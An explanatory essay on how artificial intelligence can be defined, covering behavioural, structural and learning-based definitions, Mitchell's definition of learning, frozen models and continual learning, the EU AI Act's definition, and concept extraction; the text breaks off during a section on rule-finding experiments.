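# Defining Artificial Intelligence by Learning and Concept Extraction

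## What a definition of AI is for, and the main kinds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as reasoning, planning, using language, recognising objects and learning. The name also covers the machines themselves. The field has never settled on a definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence alone. Some definitions go by what a system does, such as passing a test or doing a job, and some by how closely its internal structure resembles a brain. Others go by a process, such as learning from data or drawing general concepts from particular examples.

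### One program, several verdicts

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out on paper how an ordinary computer could play chess. The program lists every legal move, then every reply the opponent could make, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position with a formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, minus half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, plus a tenth of a point for each available move. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move that leads to the best score. This procedure is called minimax.

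In its basic form, the program always plays the same move in the same position, so anyone who beats it once can win again by repeating the game. Shannon said its chief weakness was that it "will not learn by mistakes". Its play improves only when somebody improves the program.

Whether a program counts as AI depends on the definition. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men" (quoted in Rapaport's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2020). A chess program that plays well but doesn't learn meets this definition, because most people think good chess takes thought. It fails a legal definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recommends for ethical and legal debates. Floridi's definition requires an AI system to produce useful outputs and also to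 "learn from data, improve its own behaviour".

Large institutions have split in the same way. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, ran a much faster descendant of Shannon's search and examined about 200 million positions a second. The FAQ on IBM's website for the match included the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf (1997) reports in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that IBM's answer was no. Korf thought this was plainly wrong. IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, but chess was one of the field's original problems, and heuristic search (search guided by a rough scoring rule) was one of its earliest techniques.

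The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are non-binding and explain which systems fall under the EU's AI Act. They can be quoted both for and against treating a chess program as AI. One paragraph lists search methods among the techniques that make a system AI. Nine paragraphs later, the guidelines give a chess program that uses minimax search as an example of a system that may fall outside the Act, noting that such a program can assess positions without prior learning from data. But the Act does not require learning. It requires a system to "infer" how to produce its outputs, and its preamble allows the system to do so from encoded rules and logic.

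### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

People in these disputes agree about how the program works, but they want to use the word for different purposes. Wang distinguishes two such purposes. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a term. An easy one for AI is "whatever AI researchers have been doing", which is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a paper belongs in the journal. With a working definition, a researcher decides what "AI" will mean in a project, and therefore what the project is trying to build. Wang thinks this dictionary definition would be a hopeless working definition, because AI researchers have been doing incompatible things. Rapaport, replying to Wang, makes much the same distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking definitions.

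Korf's case for counting Deep Blue as AI rests largely on the dictionary sense of the term. He appeals to what the field has worked on and what its early books contain. His case seems right for that sense, but it doesn't count against a narrower working definition that someone has openly adopted for a reason.

Legal definitions also prescribe, but their purpose is to settle who must obey a rule. The wording that best guides a laboratory is unlikely to be the best for this purpose too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical functionality, while policymakers favour definitions that compare AI with human thinking and behaviour.

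The same is true of recent systems as of old chess machines. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that recent systems are artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was judged against six positions on what AGI means, and it passed only under the one that measures performance on tasks. It failed under three others, including one that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The fifth position defines AGI by economic effect and gave no verdict without evidence about replaced workers, and the sixth rejects yes-or-no answers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve some caution. The disagreement between the positions is hard to dismiss, however, because the same evidence was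 used for all six.

### Carnap's four tests

If a working definition is a choice, it can be better or worse, but not true or false in the ordinary way. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, faced this problem around 1950 with the word "probability". His remedy, which he called explication, was to replace a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful in science. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, and Wang both use Carnap's four requirements for a good replacement.

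The first criterion is similarity, which means that people should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but fails because it has nothing to do with intelligence. For AI, Wang takes similarity to mean that a definition must cover an ordinary human being and leave room for minds unlike ours, without covering every program that sorts a list. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe AI in terms of doing "the right thing", and *Stop Saying "AI"* raises the problem that a toaster also does the right thing whenever it toasts bread properly.

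Exactness means that the rules for using the concept are clear enough to connect it with the rest of science, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Defining intelligence as "the ability to think" is not exact, because "think" needs a definition just as much. For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it lets people state many general laws. Wang adds that the definition should help someone designing a system decide what to put in and what to leave out. Chen points out that fruitfulness can be seen only later, in the theories that use the concept. Simplicity is the least contested requirement, and Wang's only reason for it is that a simpler concept is easier to use.

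The requirements can conflict. Carnap's own example was "fish", which in its older, looser sense included whales and dolphins. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, giving up some similarity to the old concept to support more general truths. Defining AI as whatever learns from data looks like the same kind of trade. The definition is short and fairly exact, but it excludes Shannon's chess program, which people in the field have treated as AI from the start. Whether that exclusion is justified depends on what the narrower concept lets people explain or build. Wang admits that how much weight to give each requirement is subjective, so two careful people can rank the same definitions differently without either being mistaken.

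### Wang's five kinds

Carnap also found that people arguing about probability often used one word for two things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no wider concept covered both. Wang thinks something similar has happened to "AI" and uses some simple notation to show it.

Any agent, human or machine, can be described over a stretch of time by three sequences: its percepts P (whatever it takes in), its internal states S, and its actions A. If H is a human and C is a computer, a working definition of AI specifies the respect in which C has to resemble H. In the table, P, S and A stand for whole sequences, p, s and a for single items in them, and i and j for particular moments.

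| Kind | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Given similar input, the computer passes through internal states like those of a human brain and produces similar output |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Similar input leads to similar output, whatever happens in between |
| Capability | p_C(i) ≈ p_H(j), a_C(i) ≈ a_H(j) | Given a problem like one a person has solved, the computer produces a similar solution |
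| Function | a_C(i) = f_C(p_C(i)), a_H(j) = f_H(p_H(j)), f_C ≈ f_H | The computer gets from problem to solution by a mapping like a person's, though the actual problems and solutions may differ |
| Principle | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H | The computer's whole course of behaviour depends on its whole experience in the way a person's does |

Structure definitions lead to projects that simulate the brain. Shannon's chess program does not qualify under them, and he said explicitly that nobody need design a chess strategy "in our own image". The best-known behaviour definition is the popular reading of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, so a program that can only play chess would fail.

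Under a capability definition, the program counts as AI if chess is on the list of problems that require intelligence. The difficulty is deciding what to list. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed listing the jobs people ordinarily do for a living. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford proposed counting all of computer science as AI. Wang objects that the term "AI" would then be unnecessary.

Function definitions divide AI into functions such as search, reasoning, learning, planning and perception, much as a typical AI textbook divides them into chapters. Shannon's program performs well at search but does not learn. Wang objects that researchers specify each function separately, on conflicting assumptions, and then cannot fit the pieces together. Rapaport defines AI as the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and spells out cognition as a long list of abilities. He is less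 worried about fragmentation and notes that it has not seriously held back mathematics or physics.

Wang's more ambitious claim is that the five kinds of definition set different goals. Success at one need not bring success at another, and a project that pursues several needs to know which takes priority. This seems right at least for the chess program, which in 1997 met nearly every requirement of a capability definition but had come no closer to resembling the human brain.

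### Where learning fits

Learning appears in two of the scheme's categories. In function definitions, it is one ability among several, and a system without it can still count as AI because of its other abilities. Some principle definitions, including Wang's own definition by adaptation, equate intelligence with learning.

The small f maps one percept to one action, while the capital F maps the whole history of percepts to the whole course of behaviour, so what an agent does today can depend on what happened to it last year. Only F allows for learning from experience over a lifetime. Shannon's program also has an F, but it just applies the same f afresh at every turn. Shannon defined a chess "position" to include the few facts about the past that the rules require, such as whether the king has moved, so the program needs no other history.

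Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the contrast as curves of S(t), which now stands for a system's problem-solving ability at time t. For a fixed program the curve is flat, so its slope S′(t) is zero. For a typical machine-learning system it climbs during training and then levels off. For a system that never stops adapting it keeps climbing at a roughly steady rate. Wang would use "skill" for the height of the curve and "intelligence" for something closer to its slope, so Deep Blue, as a fixed program, had great skill but no intelligence.

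"Functional" is a convenient name for definitions that pick out a process that turns experience into something lasting, such as a skill, a model or a concept, regardless of the machinery that carries it out. The term covers only part of Wang's function kind, because search and planning need no experience, but it also includes principle definitions whose principle is learning. "Behavioural" can then cover Wang's behaviour and capability kinds, since both concern a system's output, and "structural" can cover the structure kind.

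In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. It holds that a state such as pain or belief is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what other states and behaviour it causes. A functional definition of AI, despite the similar name, is only a rule for applying a label, so someone who is sure that no computer could ever have a belief can use it without contradiction. The two have little in common except that neither depends on what a system is made of.

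### From Dartmouth to the moving boundary

Learning and concept formation were part of AI when the field got its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought support for a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Learning is the only specific feature mentioned in that conjecture. They wanted machines to use language, "form abstractions and concepts", solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Their topics included how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts and how a machine might form abstractions from sensory data.

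The proposal did not define intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the proposal's practical aim of securing funds, and describes how early researchers then used particular capabilities, such as reasoning, problem-solving and language use, as their guide. Rapaport, however, counts the conjecture as a forward-looking definition. It gives researchers something to attempt, but nobody could use it to decide whether a given program is AI.

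Defining AI by capabilities has its own problem. If AI means getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve, a problem stops counting as AI once a program solves it. This is called the AI effect. Wang quotes the standard joke that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet", and Rapaport traces a version of it to Bertram Raphael, in a 1971 book. In 1950, Shannon predicted that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". After Deep Blue won, McDermott noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that many people were hurrying to explain that it was not really intelligent.

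Korf worried that this harmed the field's reputation. Successful subfields such as expert systems were renamed and no longer counted as AI, which left the field with its failures. There is a trace of this effect in the European Commission's official guidance. For systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, the Commission suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing and so falls outside the definition of AI.

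People who deny that chess programs are intelligent are not always moving the goalposts. As Wang says, many people feel that running through every possibility is a rigid way to solve a problem, no matter how good the results are, and they could have said so before any machine won. A functional definition turns that feeling into a fixed criterion. Shannon's program fails it for the same reason in 1950, in 1997 and today, however often it wins and however familiar it becomes.

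### Training, parameters and models

Shannon's scoring formula is a useful introduction to the vocabulary of modern AI. Its numbers (9 for a queen, half a point for a weak pawn) are parameters, which are values that help determine what a program does and that someone can change without changing the rest of the program. Shannon set them by hand and called some of them rough estimates. He also sketched a higher-level program that would vary the numbers from game to game and keep those with which it won most often, though he thought the available methods were not very practical.

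That alternative is training, in which a procedure uses data to adjust a system's parameters automatically so that the system does better by some measure. The Commission's example is a spam filter. Developers collect emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the procedure adjusts the filter until it sorts them well. If the training has worked, the filter also sorts emails that nobody has marked. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it.

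Training produces a model. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, the fixed plan of the calculations that use them. An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

When training ends, developers commonly fix the model's parameters, and people then use what is called a frozen model. Suppose someone had carried out Shannon's idea, let the program tune its numbers over thousands of games, and then frozen it. It would again play the same move in the same position and lose the same game twice. A copy with the same numbers typed in by hand would play identically and differ only in its history. The AI Act allows a system to keep learning once it is in use but does not require it, and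 the Commission confirms that such learning does not decide whether a system counts as AI. Anyone who defines AI as learning from data has to decide whether a system that learned only during training still qualifies.

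## AI defined as learning from data

Defining AI by learning requires a definition of learning that can apply to machines. The usual starting point is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described in 1959. Like Shannon's design for chess, it searched several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a formula, but it also improved with practice.

### From Samuel to Mitchell

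Part of the improvement came from memory, which Samuel called rote learning. The program stored positions with the scores its search had given them. When a stored position came up at the far edge of a later search, the program used the stored score instead of the formula, which had the same effect as searching further ahead.

Samuel also had the program adjust the weights in its formula. At each turn it scored the current position directly, and again by searching ahead. The score from the search draws on more information, so the program treated any gap between the two as an error and shifted the weights to reduce it. Samuel had two versions play each other, one that adjusted its weights as it played and one that kept its weights fixed during a game but copied its opponent's weights whenever it lost. He reported that eight to ten hours of play could produce a program that played better than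 he did.

Textbooks often credit Samuel with defining machine learning as the study of how computers can learn "without being explicitly programmed". The phrase does not appear in his 1959 paper, where he makes the milder prediction that learning from experience should eventually remove the need for much detailed programming. The definition is also poor, because it rules out explicit programming but does not explain what learning is.

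Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, gave a more careful definition in a 1983 essay. He defined learning as adaptive changes in a system that let it do the same task, or other tasks from the same population, more efficiently and effectively the next time. Including other tasks matters because a system that improves only on the exact cases it has already seen has learned very little. But the definition leaves out what causes the change, so taken literally it would count a faster processor, or a new rule that a programmer types in, as learning.

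Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning as improvement caused by experience. A program learns from experience E if E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. For Samuel's program, T is playing checkers, P could be the share of games won, and E is the games it has played.

Mitchell's definition of learning mentions neither intelligence nor AI. *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024) nevertheless lists it among the scientific definitions of AI. Using it that way requires an added premise, such as that every system that learns is AI, or that only systems that learn are AI. The first premise would count some very simple statistical methods as AI, and the second would exclude much of the field's early work.

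### A spam filter in numbers

Suppose a developer has 100 emails, of which people have labelled 40 as spam and 60 as legitimate. The word "prize" appears in 20 of the spam emails (50%) and 3 of the legitimate ones (5%), so it is ten times as common in spam. The word "meeting" appears in 2 of the spam emails (5%) and 24 of the legitimate ones (40%), so it is eight times as common in legitimate email.

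A simple filter starts from the overall odds of spam, 40 to 60, and multiplies them by the ratio for each telling word it finds. For an email containing "prize", the odds become 40/60 × 10, or about 6.7 to 1, which is an 87% chance of spam. If the email also contains "meeting", the odds fall to 6.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.83 to 1, and the chance of spam is 45%. A filter that blocks anything above 50% would let this email through. Nobody wrote a rule about emails that mention both prizes and meetings. (The method treats the words as independent pieces of evidence, which is rarely quite true.)

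To see whether the filter has learned, the developer tests it on 1,000 other emails, of which 400 are spam. T is sorting emails, E is the labelled examples, and P is the share of emails the filter sorts correctly.

| Labelled examples | Spam blocked (of 400) | Legitimate email blocked (of 600) | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything goes through) | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 300 | 30 | 87% |
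| 10,000 | 380 | 12 | 96.8% |

These invented results meet Mitchell's definition, since P rises with E. But if P were the share of legitimate email that gets through, the untrained filter would have a perfect score, and training would only have lowered that score. Whether a program has learned therefore depends partly on the choice of P.

It also depends on which cases they measure. A program that stores all 10,000 labelled emails and looks them up will sort those emails perfectly, but it will do no better than the untrained filter on the 1,000 new ones, unless some are repeats. Developers therefore test a model on examples they kept out of its training.

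### Wang's objection

Wang objects that mainstream machine learning has narrowed the meaning of learning. Usually, one algorithm takes in data, produces another algorithm, and then stops. In the spam example, the first algorithm counts words and the second uses the counts to sort email. People, by contrast, learn while they work, on tasks that nobody listed in advance, and never finish learning.

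This objection seems fair as a description of common practice, but less so as a criticism of Mitchell's definition, which doesn't require E to stop. A spam filter that updates its counts whenever a user moves an email out of the spam folder would also satisfy it. The objection is stronger against T and P, because somebody has to choose them before anyone can apply the definition, whereas a child who takes up a new interest changes both.

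### Is learning the whole of intelligence?

Even a perfect definition of learning might cover only part of intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws on research into human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Learning is one of the eight basic faculties, along with perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

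They define learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. It includes forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others, practising a skill and picking up language. Memory is a separate faculty because either can fail without the other. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a fact and later loses it has a memory problem.

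Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on each faculty and comparing its scores with those of a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that reasons superbly but learns nothing would have a very uneven profile. They expect this serious weakness would make it fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but its other scores would still count. If intelligence is defined simply as learning, those other scores would not measure intelligence.

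The best argument for that view is that in today's AI the other faculties come from learning. Nobody programs a language model to reason or plan; it acquires those abilities during training. But an ability can keep working after the learning that produced it has stopped, so it seems more accurate to say that learning is how current systems get most of their intelligence. The ten-part scheme is also open to doubt, since its designers call it a starting point and expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines.

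### Four easier cases

A mechanical thermostat closes a switch when the room gets cold and opens it when the room warms up. It senses its surroundings and acts on them, so it is hard to exclude under loose definitions of AI. A definition based on learning excludes it easily, because nothing that happened last winter affects what the thermostat does this winter. Some newer thermostats record when people turn the dial and gradually come to anticipate them. These do learn, if the performance measure P is how rarely anyone overrides the setting. But few people would call them intelligent, which is a reason to doubt that learning is enough for intelligence.

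Linear regression raises that doubt more sharply. It fits a straight line to data, for example to predict the price of a flat from its floor area, by choosing the slope and intercept that minimize the squared errors on past sales. Data on more sales usually improves the predictions, so regression passes Mitchell's test.

Dahlke accepts that regression meets the formal criteria but does not want to call it AI, because a person decides which variables go into the model and how they combine. He distinguishes this model fitting from concept learning, in which a program develops its own model of the world. He admits that the distinction is not sharp. Lasso regression, for example, drops unhelpful variables automatically, and people still choose a neural network's architecture. The difference seems to be one of degree, and Mitchell's definition sets no threshold.

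The opposite problem arises with a hand-written expert system, which applies rules that its builders collected from specialists, such as which symptoms suggest which disease. It might diagnose better than most doctors, but it handles its ten-thousandth patient exactly as it handled its first. Like Shannon's chess program, it therefore fails a definition that requires learning. Such a definition excludes two of the field's best-known kinds of program.

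### The frozen model

A frozen language model is harder to classify because it learned only during training. It qualifies as AI if the definition is "a system that has learned", but seems not to if the definition is "a system that learns". Under the second definition, the intelligence would belong to the training process that produced the model.

If past learning is enough to make a program AI, then a trained program is AI and a copy typed in by hand is not, which seems odd because the two behave identically. But regulators still have good reason to care whether a program was trained. Training can set billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and nobody may know what they encode.

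A definition of intelligence that requires present learning fits some people poorly. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. It would be strange to call him merely the product of an intelligent process. He differs from a frozen model in that practice still improved some of his motor skills, but his case suggests that a mind can lose most of its ability to learn and keep much of its intelligence.

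Frozen models also do something that looks like learning. Suppose a user gives a model five film reviews, labels the favourable ones "blick" and the unfavourable ones "dax", and then asks about a sixth. A capable model will usually pick the right label, although the labels are new and no parameter has changed. This is called in-context learning, and within the conversation it satisfies Mitchell's definition, because the examples are experience and performance improves with them. The model does not retain the labels' meanings in a new conversation. Continual learning, by contrast, is the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems do not have it built in. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that robust systems should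 also be able to keep what they learn.

The answer can change again if "the system" includes more than the model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, identifies three assumptions behind older work on continual learning: that learning happens in a dedicated training stage, that a system's abilities reside in its parameters, and that learning works by gradient-based updates (small changes to the parameters that reduce error) on data supplied from outside. The survey drops all three. It counts changes to the harness, the software around a model, as learning, and the harness can store notes and instructions between conversations. A model with fixed parameters and a growing file of notes is then part of a system that learns. The system could even include a company's staff, in which case it learns when they collect complaints about one model and train a better one.

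### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that in-context learning cannot do everything that changing the parameters does, at least in a model trained by imitation. If it could, freezing a model would hardly matter. Language models get much of their ability by imitation, through predicting what people wrote. Byrnes's argument goes against the expectation that a good enough imitation of a person would learn continually, because people do.

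Byrnes's main example replaces the person with a deep Q network that learns the video game Breakout. This neural network learns by trial and error how valuable each move is, and changes its parameters as it plays. A second network, of the kind used in language models, is trained on a million steps of this learning to predict the first network's next move. Its parameters are then frozen, and it plays the game itself. The first network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and might find strategies it had never used before. Byrnes asks whether the second network would do the same.

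Byrnes thinks a network with fixed parameters cannot, in practice, imitate a large algorithm that keeps learning. The network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm, including the one the original program runs, and copy it, but a real network can represent only what fits into its fixed sequence of calculations. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it and let its parameters change, which is no longer imitation.

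He applies the same reasoning to people. A model may imitate someone today, and may imitate the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he thinks it cannot go through that month of study in a way that would extend to years of work on a field missing from its training data. He proposes an experiment, which nobody has run, of training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed and then putting linear algebra textbooks into its input. He predicts that the model would fail to build on them, because each idea depends on others that are equally unfamiliar.

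Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of parameter updates. He does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never reach superintelligence.

One reply is that a model does not have to do all its learning in a single pass through its network. It can write down a partial insight, reread it and build on it, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more material to read, which the same unchanged network has to interpret from scratch every time it produces another word. His critics respond that further training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text. This is possible, but neither side has shown how much such training would help.

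Other critics accept the limit but attribute it to the design of current networks rather than to imitation. A network that carries a large internal state from step to step could in principle update that state as a learner updates its parameters. In one informal test, a small network of this type was trained to imitate 50 steps of a simple method for choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning up to step 100. But that method requires little more than keeping a count and average for each machine, which is much simpler than developing a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes suggested a better test, in which the imitator's training data ends before its teacher has finished improving, to see whether the imitator goes on to perform better than anything in that data.

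### Notes or new parameters?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay which is not a reply to Byrnes, proposes a more practical approach. A model finishes each task by writing short memories, which stay in its input from then on, and longer documentation, which it can look up when needed. In the essay's example, a model can take in a million tokens at once, and half of that space is for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them.

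The essay concedes that real gains in intelligence would come only with each new model, which considerably narrows its disagreement with Byrnes. Notes can tell a model which language a client prefers or where a company keeps its files. Byrnes is asking about new ways of understanding things, which notes may fail to convey to a reader who lacks the background. How much ordinary work requires learning new ways of understanding is an open question, and some forecasts of advanced AI depend on the answer.

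*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests the choice between notes and parameters by comparing eight ways of updating a language model, mainly on Qwen3-8B, which is fairly small at about 8 billion parameters. Some methods leave the parameters alone and rewrite the model's instructions or a running playbook. Others retrain the model on examples or rewards, or compress information into small add-ons or temporary changes.

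The tasks arrive in K stages. If R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on stage j after it has been through stage i, and R(0, j) is its accuracy before any updating, two averages summarise the results:

- Backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over the stages before the last. A negative value means that later learning has damaged earlier learning.
- Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k) over the stages after the first. A positive value means that earlier stages have helped with a stage that the model has not yet trained on.

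This amounts to Mitchell's definition with a timetable, since it tracks how each new piece of experience changes performance on old and future tasks.

In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the biology stage began. The most stable method changed the model's parameters while keeping its answers close to its earlier ones. It was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

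The same stability became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers took questions from monthly copies of Wikipedia, covering both changed and unchanged facts. On the unchanged facts, the stable method's score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instructions scored best on changed facts but again somewhat lowered scores on the unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for correct answers, was the best of the parameter-changing methods on this test. It did badly on a third test, predicting share prices from company filings, where the rewards were mostly noise.

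Notes did help with chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. But the study concludes that methods based on instructions alone are not enough in most of the situations it covers.

This somewhat supports Byrnes, since writing things down did not replace changing the parameters. It is weaker evidence against *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which predicts that note-taking will improve as models get better at judging what a later reader needs to know. An 8-billion-parameter model is a poor test of that prediction. The study also warns that its results might change with larger models, or with models that reason at length before answering.

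### Learning in European law

Although this dispute is unresolved, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a legal definition of AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

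The word "may" makes learning in use optional. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to such learning as "self-learning capabilities" and defines inference as covering both producing outputs and deriving models or algorithms from data. The European Commission reads "infers how" as referring mainly to when developers build the system, and adds that the elements of the definition need not all be present both then and in use. A frozen model therefore qualifies because of how it was built. This is sensible given the Act's purpose, since a frozen model that screens job applicants can do as much harm as one that is still learning, although a system that keeps changing is harder to test.

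The Act also accepts inference from encoded rules, so it does not define AI purely by learning. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. It describes such systems as learning from rules and facts instead of from data, which is a very loose use of the word "learning". But Recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An expert system seems to fit both descriptions, and the guidelines do not fully resolve this. A later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

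The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. Besides programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as the chess program, the adopted text describes three groups of systems that can fall outside the definition, on the general ground that they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output:

- Basic data processing covers databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. These follow fixed instructions or present data without learning, reasoning or modelling.
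- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation include some that use linear or logistic regression, and some that use machine learning to speed up a weather simulation or share out a satellite's bandwidth. The guidelines treat these too as basic data processing.
- Simple prediction systems include one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The guidelines accept that such systems may technically use machine learning, and exclude them because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

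The first group fits a definition by learning quite well, but the other two do not. A model that learns to predict satellite traffic has learned from data by any of the definitions above, so it is hard to see how it counts as basic data processing, which the guidelines describe as involving no learning at any stage. The guidelines exclude simple predictors because of how well they perform, which is a behavioural test. The Commission seems to be using these exceptions to supply the threshold that learning lacks. The exceptions matter less in practice than they appear to, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

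According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months depending on the type, and added two prohibited practices. The annotated text *Recital 12* shows that the recital still has its original wording.

The Act's definition closely follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI principles many governments have adopted. Dahlke quotes the OECD's wording, which dates from a 2023 revision and uses the same phrase about inferring how to generate outputs. The main difference is that the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, which says AI systems "vary in their levels" of both, while the EU moved them into the definition itself. The Commission treats some autonomy as required and adaptiveness as optional.

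## AI defined as extracting concepts

Dahlke excluded linear regression from AI by reserving the term for concept learning. Some other definitions are similarly based on whether a system can extract a concept, meaning that it learns the concept from examples without being given a definition.

A concept, in this sense, is a reusable way of grouping cases that lets a system classify, predict or reason about new ones. The program that looked up stored emails had no such grouping, because its table covered only the emails already in it. The filter that counted words had a poor one, because nobody could use it to recognise the same swindle in a phone call. Some concepts are more reusable than others, so a definition of AI as concept extraction must specify how reusable a concept has to be.

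Test scores do not always show whether a system has learned a concept or memorised patterns. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on thousands of puzzles. Each puzzle gave eight examples of an artificial mathematical rule, which the model had to work out. If the model had learned how to find rules, it should also have improved on a kind of rule left out of the training. Instead, its accuracy on that kind often fell, in one case by 25.5 percentage points. The study concludes that the model had memorised superficial patterns.

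Researchers also disagree about what a system has when it has a concept. The table applies four accounts to the letter A.

| Account | What the system has | When a new shape counts as an A |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A condition, such as two slanting lines that meet at the top with a bar between them | It meets the condition |
| Prototype | A typical A and a way of measuring similarity | It is closer to the typical A than to other typical letters |
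| Program | Instructions for drawing an A, with room for variation | The instructions could plausibly have produced it |
| Network pattern | A pattern of activity that As cause inside a neural network | It causes that pattern, which the rest of the network can then use |

### Finding a rule

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin treated concepts as rules and watched people look for them. They laid out 81 cards that varied in the number of figures (one, two or three), their shape (cross, circle or square), their color (red, green or black) and the number of borders (one, two or three). The experimenter chose a rule, such as "red and circle", and pointed out one card that satisfied it. The participant then picked other cards, and the experimenter said whether each one satisfied the rule.

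For each attribute, an "and" rule either requires one of three values or leaves the attribute out. Four attributes therefore give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules, or 255 without the empty rule that accepts every card. The first positive card cuts these to 15, because any attribute that matters must have the value shown on that card. Some participants then used a strategy called focusing, in which they changed one attribute at a time. If the first card has three red circles and two borders, the next choice might be three green circles with two borders. A "yes" shows that colour is irrelevant, and a "no" shows that red is required. Four such choices always identify the rule, and participants don't have to remember all 15 possibilities.

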